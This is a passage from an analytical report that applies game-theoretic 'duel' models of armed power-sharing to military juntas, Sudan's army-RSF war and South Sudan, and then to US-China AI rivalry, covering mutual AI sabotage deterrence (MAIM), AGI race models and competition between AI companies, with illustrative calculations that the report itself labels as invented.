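Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), in *Military Rule*, distinguish a strongman, whom other officers can't restrain, from a military regime, in which a group of officers can limit the leader. Military regimes are the closer match to armed power-sharing. They don't last as long as democracies or other autocracies, and their leaders lose power more often, usually to fellow officers. Military rulers who created a civilian support party lasted three times as long, on average, as those who had none.

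Governments seem to be fragile when the partners can overthrow one another, as the models predict. But many juntas break up without fighting. Geddes and colleagues find that officers facing an economic crisis or strong opposition often negotiate a return to the barracks, partly because they want to keep the army united. A general who goes back to his old job still has a rank and a salary. In the duel, an eliminated party gets nothing, so the model exaggerates how much a losing faction would risk to stay in power.

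Removing the leader does not necessarily end the arrangement, either. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz assembled data on 280 autocratic regimes and found that only about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime. In the rest, the same group stayed in charge under someone new. Analysts assessing whether a ruling group will last should therefore not treat every coup as its collapse.

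### Disarmament after civil wars

Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) found that negotiation ended 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20 percent of civil wars. Walter attributed the difference to the period when the parties to a civil war must disarm and merge their forces, which leaves the rebels exposed. In her cases, negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the settlement and usually failed when none did.

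This is the sudden shift in power that Fearon and Powell describe, and Walter's result is good evidence that such shifts matter outside a model. The result does not prove that a guarantee would have saved the failed settlements, because outside powers may prefer to guarantee deals that already look likely to hold, and a government that wants peace is more likely to admit foreign troops.

An election can create the same gap. In *Credible Power Sharing Agreements* (2000), Wantchekon describes a majority party that cooperates before the vote and becomes repressive once it controls the state's forces. A minority that foresees this may start a war first. Wantchekon calls this war preemptive, though the motive he describes is closer to preventive.

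In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie examined 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and recorded whether each settlement divided political, territorial, military or economic power. Peace was more likely to last when a settlement covered more of these areas, presumably because a group with several forms of protection has less to fear from losing one.

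Their military category combines terms that affect *p* and *q* very differently. Some settlements merge the rival forces, while a few let each side keep its own. The count also records what the parties agreed to on paper, which may differ greatly from what they did. In another study, of 16 agreements signed between 1980 and 1996, Hoddie and Hartzell found that peace held best where the parties fully carried out the military terms. But parties that intend to keep the peace are also the most likely to carry out such terms, so implementation may partly reflect their intentions.

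The choice to share power creates a similar difficulty. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* models governments as deciding whether to share power based on the threat they face. Power-sharing will look less effective at preventing war than it is if governments share power mainly with dangerous rivals, and more effective than it is if they do so only where peace is already likely.

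### Rivals who can both retake the capital

In *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* (2018), Roessler and Ohls argue that without strong institutions or outside guarantors, a ruling group and its rival share power only when each could credibly threaten to recapture the state if excluded. They use mainly African evidence and treat a large group living near the capital as a strong threat. The ruler reluctantly lets such a rival into the government, accepting a higher risk of a coup in exchange for a lower risk of civil war. The rival knows that if it seized full power, the ruler's supporters would come back to fight.

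Roessler and Ohls's groups can still fight after losing their positions in government, which is why their argument seems to contradict the sequential duel, where no deal survives if both sides shoot well. A minister dismissed by the president may still have half a million supporters living an hour from the palace. That is a form of second-strike capability, so the better model is the simultaneous exchange, in which a strong rival makes an attack less attractive.

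Bormann and Steinwand reach a compatible result in *Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, using data from 137 states between 1946 and 2013. Sharing power can lower the risk of rebellion while the risk of a coup persists. That arrangement may help the country but hurt the ruler, because coups are often much more likely than rebellions to displace a ruler, as Meng and colleagues note from Roessler's earlier work. This helps explain why some leaders exclude dangerous groups even when that makes civil war more likely.

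There is also some evidence that governments match each group's share of power to its strength. In *How Is Power Shared In Africa?*, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2012) studied the ethnicity of cabinet ministers since independence and found that African rulers allocate posts roughly in proportion to each group's population. The pattern held even for the most powerful ministries. However, population is only a rough guide to military strength, and a proportional cabinet can include a minister whose group has no soldiers.

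### Sudan: two armies in one government

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of the Janjaweed militias that fought for Sudan's government in Darfur. President Omar al-Bashir built them up as a counterweight to the regular army. In April 2019 the two forces removed him together. The military then promised elections within 39 months. Meng and colleagues cite this as an example of a promise that weak institutions could not make credible.

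On 25 October 2021, Sudan's generals seized power from their civilian partners. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* (2025) lists the coup as one of eleven successful takeovers in Africa. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the army chief, led the ruling council. His deputy was Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who commanded the Rapid Support Forces (RSF).

Nobody can give exact power shares, because neither force published full accounts. The army controlled a large network of companies, and Hemedti's family had a major gold business. The RSF also earned money by sending fighters to Yemen. Burhan held the higher office, and the army's share, *a*, was probably above one half. Hemedti's gold and foreign contracts depended on his fighters, so giving up the RSF would also endanger most of his income.

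Each side had some chance of eliminating the other's leadership. The RSF had perhaps 100,000 fighters, many of them in Khartoum near the palace, the airport and army headquarters. The army had the air force and most of the heavy weapons. On the first day of the war, RSF fighters attacked Burhan's residence and the army bombed RSF bases, but both commanders survived. That would be unsurprising even if each side had, say, a 30 percent chance of success. Both forces also had troops across the country who could keep fighting after a defeat in the capital.

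The planned merger gave Hemedti a preventive motive. In December 2022 the generals and several civilian groups signed a framework agreement that called for civilian rule and a single army. The army wanted to absorb the RSF in about two years, while the RSF wanted about ten. They also disagreed about who would command the RSF in the meantime, which mattered because command brings control over promotions. Geddes and colleagues recount how Augusto Pinochet used that control to make Chile's army highly loyal to him within a few years.

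A version of the earlier ten-year example shows why the timetable could determine whether the two sides fight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they divide an income of 1 a year for ten years. The RSF would have a 0.4 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.1 after the merger. The army sets the terms each year and later offers the RSF no more than it could get by fighting.

| Length of merger | Income destroyed by war | RSF's value from fighting now | Best peace the army can credibly offer |
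| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years | One fifth | 3.20 | 2.80 |
| Ten years | One fifth | 3.20 | 3.66 |
| Two years | One half | 2.00 | 2.13 |

If the merger takes two years and war would do modest damage, the army can't keep the RSF content even by giving it the whole first year's income. It can if the merger takes ten years, though it has to give the RSF more than half of that income. The deal might also have survived on the short timetable if Hemedti had expected the war to be as destructive as it was (third row), but both forces may have expected a quick victory in Khartoum.

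In the last days before the war, the army also gained a motive to strike first. The parties missed their April deadlines for signing a final agreement, and around 12 April 2023 the RSF moved troops close to the air base at Merowe, north of the capital. There they threatened the aircraft that were the army's main advantage. Whatever the RSF intended, the army now had a reason to use its planes before it lost them, and the RSF had a reason to expect that.

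Fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April. Each side accused the other of firing first, and some civilian politicians blamed Islamists loyal to Bashir's old government for provoking the war. Knowing who fired first would help assign blame but explain little about the cause, because in the 60:40 duel even the partner who is satisfied with the deal shoots first if it expects an attack. If the civilian politicians were right, it would be a mistake to treat the army as a single decision-maker.

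Neither side eliminated the other. The army drove the RSF out of Khartoum in the spring of 2025. In October the RSF, which had already set up a rival government, captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur. By the end of the year each force held a large part of the country, and the war had driven roughly 12 million people from their homes. The two sides could still protect a shared source of income. After the RSF took the Heglig oil field in December, both agreed to let South Sudanese troops guard it.

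Sudan's partners kept the peace with each other for four years before the war, although both had weapons and bases in the same city throughout. If their situation had been like the duel, they would have started shooting in 2019. Their shared interest in keeping civilians from taking control may have held them together. The framework agreement removed part of that interest and required a merger without an armed outsider to guarantee it, the situation Walter considers most dangerous. Roessler and Ohls's argument also fits, since the merger would have taken away the independent force that made Hemedti worth including.

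### South Sudan: a merger that stalled

In South Sudan, President Salva Kiir and his rival Riek Machar went to war in December 2013, five months after Kiir dismissed Machar as vice-president. A first settlement brought Machar back to Juba in 2016 with his own armed guards, and within three months the two forces were fighting in the capital. The parties signed a new agreement in 2018, and Machar returned to government in 2020. The parties repeatedly delayed creating a unified army.

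That delay left two chains of command in place, but it also meant that Machar would not lose his remaining forces all at once. The agreement lasted much longer than the first one. In March 2025, amid fighting between government troops and a militia that the government linked to Machar, the authorities put him under house arrest, and in September they charged him with murder and treason. In the terms of the duel, Kiir had a good chance of disabling Machar, who had little in Juba to retaliate with. Arresting him also left most of the prize intact. Slow disarmament can keep the weaker partner from starting a preventive war, but it does not protect him from arrest if he lives where the stronger partner controls the police.

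### Why the duel predicts too many attacks

Svolik counts 205 insider removals over 63 years. If there were about 70 dictatorships in an average year, a dictator's chance of being removed by insiders was roughly one in 20 each year. Failed coups are almost as common as successful ones in the Cline Center's data, so a rough estimate is one attempt per dictatorship every ten years. In Model II, with nothing to deter them, the partners would shoot in the first year.

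Severe penalties for failure are not enough to close this gap. Suppose a minister receives 10 percent of the spoils and would get 60 percent after a successful coup, but would lose everything if it failed. He gains on average if his chance of success is above 17 percent. In the Cline Center's data, 54 percent of the coups that were attempted succeeded. At those odds, nearly every such minister would gain on average by trying.

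But that success rate applies only to people who decided to act. Most ministers never see such a good opportunity, and the 281 conspiracies that went no further suggest that many plotters wait for one or lose their nerve. Because death is worse than having no income, a plotter would also demand better odds. These explanations are plausible, but data on coups cannot show which matters most, because nobody can observe the chances that inactive ministers thought they had.

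Governments that start wars often misjudge their odds too. Lindley and a colleague found that the states that began major wars won 73 percent of them in the 1800s but only 33 percent after 1945. Some may have fought because they expected to fare even worse if they waited, but such a poor record would be unlikely if attackers knew *p* and *q*. An observer who calculates that an attack would fail therefore can't assume that the attacker agrees.

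The models are more useful for identifying dangerous changes than for predicting how often partners will fight. The failed settlements Walter studied and Sudan's merger both involved a large loss of strength, and nobody could credibly promise to make up for it. Roessler and Ohls's evidence from African governments is consistent with the claim that the threat of retaliation protects a deal. In a real partnership, a planned date for merging two armies is therefore a better warning sign than the fact that both partners are armed.

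## States that could disable each other's AI projects

Sudan's war began as the RSF faced a merger that would have left it much weaker. Some analysts expect the United States and China to face a similar moment, when one of them is about to complete an AI system that the other cannot match. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states in this position will threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, and that governments can turn such threats into a stable form of deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

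### What MAIM threatens, and when

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole access to it might develop new weapons so quickly that nobody could resist, and might find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, add that the rivals would face a commitment problem, because no promise could reassure them. For example, an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

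The threat is an escalation ladder. A state would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Starting with milder measures gives the other side a chance to stop and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

A bid for AI dominance would trigger the threat. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems go from helping human researchers to doing all AI research themselves, with each generation designing the next. This might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. It would also increase the risk that people lose control of the resulting AI, so even a state's allies might want to stop it.

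Several measures are meant to keep MAIM stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Inspections would gradually replace spying. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states have an arrangement that is easier to verify.

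Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In this report's terms, most such sabotage would be preventive, because the attacker would fear a rival's future strength. Mutual assured destruction, by contrast, relies on punishing an attack that has already happened.

### The duel's terms applied to AI projects

In the duel, the two parties already share the prize, and the winner takes the loser's part. Here the prize is influence over the world's economy and security, and superintelligence might let one state take all of it. Sabotage protects the attacker's own share or gives it time to finish its own system first, but it doesn't give the attacker the victim's share. The victim may be unable to tell whether the attacker meant to protect its share or to finish first.

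Here, the elimination probabilities *p* and *q* are the chances that one strike stops the other side's project. A state that loses its largest data centres still has its government, army and engineers, so the length of the delay matters as much as the chance of success. As in Caro-Burnett and colleagues' model, a state has less reason to attack a rival that will recover. But if the attacker can complete a decisive system within a year, delaying the rival by a year is as useful as stopping it permanently.

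A state can usually still retaliate after its data centres are destroyed, because its spies, soldiers and missiles are elsewhere, whereas a faction whose leaders have been arrested may have no way to respond. The state can sabotage the attacker's AI project in turn, impose sanctions or use military force. So *k*, the chance that a party retaliates after being hit, should be high if the state knows whom to blame. It would fall if states came to depend on their most advanced AI to run their cyber forces, because a single strike could then disable both.

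The surviving fraction *s* depends on how far the conflict escalates. Covert sabotage might destroy a tiny part of what the two states share, while a nuclear war would destroy most of it. This is a problem for MAIM because a state can believably threaten mild sabotage, which risks little, but for the same reason the threat may not deter anyone.

Power-sharing between these states then depends on whether an AI lead would produce a lasting shift in power. If it would, the trailing state faces a large and sudden loss, and Robert Powell argues that no credible deal can make up for such a loss. The loss is much smaller if the trailing state can copy or steal the new system within months.

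Wohlstetter's Cold War advice was to put missiles where they could survive an attack, whereas under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain exposed to one. The two positions are compatible if data centres serve the role that cities did in nuclear deterrence. Each side leaves its data centres vulnerable, as hostages to the other, and only the forces that threaten them need to survive.

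### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. States P and Q each hold half of the influence at stake, and each has an AI project. A single strike by either state has a 60 percent chance of stopping the other's project. If only one project survives, the state that has it gains all of the influence. If both projects survive, or neither does, each state keeps its half.

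Suppose first that sabotage is permanent and a successful strike prevents any reply. P's first strike succeeds 60 percent of the time, and P then wins. If the strike fails, P keeps its half only if Q's strike fails too. P's expected share from striking is therefore 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.68, well above the 0.5 it has now.

Now suppose that a hit stops a project for only a year, and that a state with the only working project has a 20 percent chance of finishing in that time. If it doesn't finish, its rival recovers and the old division returns. P's gain from striking falls from 0.18 to 0.036, a fifth of what it was.

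If retaliation is assured, Q attacks P's project even if P has already disabled Q's. P then has the only surviving project with probability 0.24, and so does Q. In every other case the existing division stands, so P's expected share is exactly 0.5 and it gains nothing by attacking. Two hits disable both projects but otherwise leave the states as they were, whereas in Brams and Kilgour's simultaneous duel two hits leave both parties with nothing. Retaliation here therefore cancels the attacker's advantage without ruining the attacker.

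An attack might also start a wider war. The table subtracts 0.05 for this risk, equivalent to a roughly one in ten chance that P loses everything it has.

| Effect of a hit | Can the victim reply? | P's value from striking | After the risk of war | P's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent | No | 0.680 | 0.630 | Strike |
| One-year delay | No | 0.536 | 0.486 | Hold fire |
| Permanent | Always | 0.500 | 0.450 | Hold fire |
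| One-year delay | Always | 0.500 | 0.450 | Hold fire |

Either change is enough to make P hold fire, but neither is completely reliable. If the delay is temporary but a hit still prevents a reply, P strikes when its chance of finishing within the year is above about 28 percent. Temporary sabotage therefore becomes more tempting late in the race. Assured retaliation deters strikes between equals, but if P's strikes succeeded 80 percent of the time and Q's only 40 percent, P could expect 0.70 from an exchange of strikes that do permanent damage.

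The example also assumes that P keeps its half if it does nothing. A state that expects its rival to win the race can't count on that, so it has a preventive reason to attack.

### Would a state see the danger in time?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence effective. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear trigger, visible attacks, a victim who knows who attacked, and a shared understanding of the other six features. They think it may also lack the remaining three: retaliatory forces that are likely to survive, a good chance that those forces reach their targets, and weapons that do not act on their own.

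In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold discusses the difficulty of observing a rival's AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms and more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread across many laboratories. The spying needed to follow it could itself cause a crisis, because the same agents could steal the technology.

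In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service and Washington concludes that China is racing to superintelligence. Such errors could be common even with good intelligence. If one in 20 suspicious projects were a real bid for dominance, and analysts correctly identified 90 percent of both the real bids and the harmless projects, about two thirds of their alarms would still be false.

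David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that a recursion is a usable trigger. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives only his own views, he argues that a recursion comes so late that a rival might have no time to react. It also has no clear starting point, because AI takes over research gradually. A model built for ordinary programming may turn out to be good at AI research, and its developers can improve it further after training. Inspectors could help, but states are supposed to admit them because of the threat of sabotage, and a state can't make that threat well until it knows what its rival is doing.

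Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Regular talks could make the line clearer, and early, mild sabotage would show a state that it had crossed the line.

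Ambiguity seems less of a problem for power grids than for AI, however, because everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, whereas a data centre running a recursion could look from outside like any other busy one. Hendrycks and Khoja's case is stronger where inspectors can see inside, but in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that monitoring AI would require intrusive access to military and economic secrets.

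Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. Inspectors could monitor both more easily, and a rival would have more time to react. But states would have to give up some useful AI as well as the dangerous kind. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary.

### Would sabotage stop a project?

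Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects but not to end them. Developers can restart from a saved version of a damaged model, and computing hardware differs from site to site, so one attack is unlikely to disable all of it. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, which he admits are a limited sample, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but AI development always continued, though more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its data centres, spread the work across many sites or move it underground.

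Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily, and that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. A powerful state could also interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all this would take so much time and effort that the state running it might fall behind.

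The two sides of this debate agree more than they seem to, since months or years of interruption is still a delay. The delay's value depends on how the saboteur uses it. One successful operation may be enough if the two governments negotiate an inspection agreement in that time. Otherwise, the saboteur has to keep attacking a project that becomes better protected each time.

The formal model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also predicts continual sabotage. It treats the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would give both the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. This would slow the race, but it would mean that deterrence had failed, because a threat that deters doesn't have to be carried out.

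### Would the threat change anyone's mind?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, raise an objection that applies even if sabotage always works. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its AI programme loses the same thing it would lose to sabotage. It may therefore have little reason to halt. If sabotage works nine times in ten, a state that ignores the threat keeps a one in ten chance of dominance, which it would give up by halting. That chance is attractive if dominance is worth 100 times what the project costs.

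Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion from the size of the stakes. A state that expects either to dominate the world or to be at a rival's mercy will accept a high risk of losing some data centres. To deter it, the rival would also have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and punishment is more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state that will not stop. The threat would make a recursion less attractive than safer methods, and protecting the project would use up resources. A state that ignored repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. They doubt that a government would continue regardless of the consequences if it expected the threat to be carried out.

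They have a stronger answer to Rehman and colleagues if a state can stop short of the line and keep its ordinary AI industry. The state would then give up only its bid for dominance by halting, while continuing would put the whole industry at risk. But this requires a line that separates dangerous AI from profitable AI, and Abecassis argues that the two tend to advance together in general-purpose models.

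The saboteur may also be afraid to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to some risk of nuclear war. A government would also have trouble justifying a missile attack on a data centre, both at home and abroad, because training a large model is a normal commercial activity. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could refuse to accept MAIM by protecting its projects, concealing their progress and threatening massive retaliation, though they call this risky.

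Hendrycks and Khoja argue that norms will change once officials understand the danger, much as nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later became policy. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely prepare operations against rivals' technology. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because the prospect of losing a project deters states regardless of who causes the loss.

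That is true of the threat to the project, but anonymity weakens two other parts of the scheme. If the victim blames sabotage on faulty equipment, the attack doesn't warn it of anything, so it can't serve as a step on an escalation ladder. An attacker that expects to remain anonymous also has little reason to fear a reply, which moves it from the lower half of the table to the upper half. It could then sabotage a peaceful rival just to get ahead.

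### Does MAIM add to the danger?

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and worry that poor intelligence will lead to premature attacks. Arnold describes a spiral much like the Hobbesian trap, set off by the suspicion that one side is close to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defence. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Without a structured way to object, a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might lose hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work and choose war instead.

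The point about blame is fair, but it doesn't establish that MAIM makes the race safer. Under MAIM, states would develop better means of sabotage and leave their projects exposed, which would raise *p* and *q*. When a hit is permanent and prevents retaliation, the gain from striking first against an equal is *p*²/2. Raising both chances from 30 to 60 percent quadruples that gain, from 0.045 to 0.18. When retaliation is assured, the gain stays at zero. Mutual vulnerability is stabilising only if each side is confident that it could still retaliate.

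### Two models of the race

Even without the threat of sabotage, the danger of superintelligence might restrain states if an unsafe system could ruin everyone. Two formal models reach opposite conclusions about whether it would. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the thinking that people do.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in May 2026, considers two states that each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy spends *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the state gains *V*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state *D*. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth

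π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and coming second is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The catastrophe appears in both expressions, so it cancels when a state compares them. Each state prefers to go first as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is.

For example, let *I* = 1, π = 0.5 and *D* = 10. States race to deploy once the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment brings an expected gain only if the prize is worth more than 12. If the prize is worth 8, the expected payoff is −2 for going first and −5 for coming second, so both states race even though they expect to lose. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 the "suicide region". Raising *D* to 100 extends this range to 102 without changing the point at which states start to race. Tan therefore expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

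Safety-minded leaders can make matters worse. If each state thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, going first seems to each to reduce the risk of catastrophe. With *D* = 10, the threshold for deployment then falls from 2 to 0.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between cautious and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first, while a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, *x*. Mutual caution is an equilibrium if

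*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The right-hand side is what a country gains on average by accelerating while its rival is cautious. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, it is 1.6. If *c* = 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* = 2, each country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be cautious | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Accelerate | 5.6 | 4.0 |

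This is a stag hunt like the one between the two frightened commanders.

The models give different results because their assumptions about the rival differ. In the right-hand column, the country suffers *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels, as *D* does in Tan's model. *c* matters only in the left-hand column, where a country can avoid the danger by holding back. Tan's comparison has no such column because one state always deploys. With a prize of 8, this excludes the outcome in which neither state deploys and both get 0, which is better than −2 or −5.

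Tan defends this by distinguishing two stages. Abraham and colleagues describe a choice before the race begins, whereas Tan's states are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. Real governments are probably somewhere in between. In the example with *c* = 2, a country should be cautious only if it thinks its rival is less than 20 percent likely to accelerate. With *c* = 16, that threshold rises to 90 percent. A larger catastrophe therefore encourages a country to show restraint unless it is certain its rival will accelerate.

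Abraham and colleagues think cooperation depends on inspections. When their game runs over many rounds, caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Tan agrees that inspections would make the early race less intense. Near the end, however, a state that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

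Neither model includes sabotage, but it could help in Tan's because a loss that falls only on the state that deploys first doesn't cancel out. If the threat of sabotage lowered that state's expected payoff by 5, the threshold in the example would rise from 2 to 12, so states would no longer rush to deploy for a prize of 8. But the suicide region would only shift to larger prizes, because the threat also makes going first less valuable. With a prize of 15, going first would give −3.5 and coming second −5, so both states would still race. Tan proposes a deposit that a state would forfeit if it deployed a system without a safety certificate, but concedes that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin.

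Tan's other remedy is a form of power-sharing. When *D* = 10, the loser of the race would have to receive about 45 percent of the prize for both states to wait until deployment was in their joint interest. But the winner would have to hand over this share after gaining the power to refuse. A promise to share would therefore be credible only if the loser could still do the winner serious harm.

### Could AI competition start a preventive war?

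Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, warns that a state might consider preventive war if it thought its rival was about to achieve superintelligence. Miles Brundage similarly writes, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, that a government that believes its nuclear deterrent will soon be useless may feel it must act while the deterrent still works.

A trailing state might gain from sabotage even if it thinks its rival will probably fail. Suppose the state holds half of the prize and would lose it all if the rival achieved dominance. Sabotage has a 60 percent chance of ending the rival's bid, and the risk of escalation again reduces the state's expected share by 0.05 of the prize. The state then gains by attacking if it thinks the rival has more than about a 17 percent chance of success. If the rival would recover from successful sabotage and finish anyway half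 the time, this threshold rises to about 33 percent.

Fearon disputes the size of the loss, arguing in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to give any state a safe way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missiles, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even AGI could not reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender could add decoys, make random choices and isolate its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not make the attacker safe, because the defender could deliver nuclear weapons by other means.

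Economic growth wouldn't solve the attacker's problem. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring a military advantage that justifies preemptive attacks. He worries more about AGI helping terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction and small groups undermine trust in society.

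If he is right that nuclear weapons would limit the trailing state's loss to, say, 0.1 instead of 0.5, that state would attack only if it thought the rival's chance of success was above 83 percent. If sabotage only delayed the rival as before, the trailing state would never attack.

Leaders act on what they believe, however. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even if such a strike were technically impossible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants discussed how the American government should respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. This result fits Mueller's concern, though an exercise can't establish what a president would do.

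Researchers also disagree about whether a lead would last. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one would become overwhelming, since China was only about six months behind when they wrote and could steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that during a recursion six months could become a huge gap in ability. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (July 2026), Jackson argues that states that lose the race to the most advanced systems may still pull ahead later if they are better at preventing and recovering from AI accidents. This is plausible if competition is gradual, but it would do little to reassure a government that expects the winner to disarm it within weeks.

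In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps and Brundage also disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security to keep up. Openness would address both concerns better than speed would, but fierce competition gives states reasons to hide what they are doing.

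Several RAND researchers would rather make AI projects harder to disable than rely on threats against them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

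This advice conflicts with MAIM, under which data centres are better left exposed, and the earlier figures illustrate the trade-off. If protection cut the chance of a successful strike from 60 to 20 percent, the gain from striking first would fall from 0.18 to 0.02, less than the expected loss from escalation. Neither state would then attack a peaceful rival, even if a successful strike did permanent damage and prevented retaliation. But protection would also make sabotage less useful to a state that feared its rival's growing lead. That state would attack only if it thought the rival's chance of dominance was above 50 percent, and by then it might consider something more destructive than sabotage.

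## AI companies and AI systems as the parties

Private companies build most of the AI projects that a rival state might sabotage, and they compete with one another. Companies in the same country share a legal system, while Libya's commanders effectively do not. A court can make a company pay for breaking a contract, and executives who ordered an attack on a competitor's data centre could go to prison. The closest a company can lawfully come to eliminating a rival is to drive it into bankruptcy, as in Wiseman's price wars.

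A government can do far more to a company than another company can. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Frontier Act, a proposed American law, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

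A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the law contributes to peace. Suppose two companies each expect half of a market, and one could sabotage the other, with a 60 percent chance of removing it for good. If the victim could not reply and nobody enforced the law, the attacker could expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 of the market, compared with 0.5 from competing honestly. If courts ruined the attacker at least 37.5 percent of the time, whether or not the sabotage worked, the attacker would do no better than by competing honestly.

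That protection disappears if the courts cannot punish a company once it has won. Only a failed attacker then faces punishment, and attacking is still worth 0.6 even if that punishment is certain. The duel would begin to apply to companies if an AI lead made the winner too powerful to punish, or if a government protected a company it favoured. Sabotage that investigators could rarely trace would have a similar effect.

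### A break-in that the company did not order

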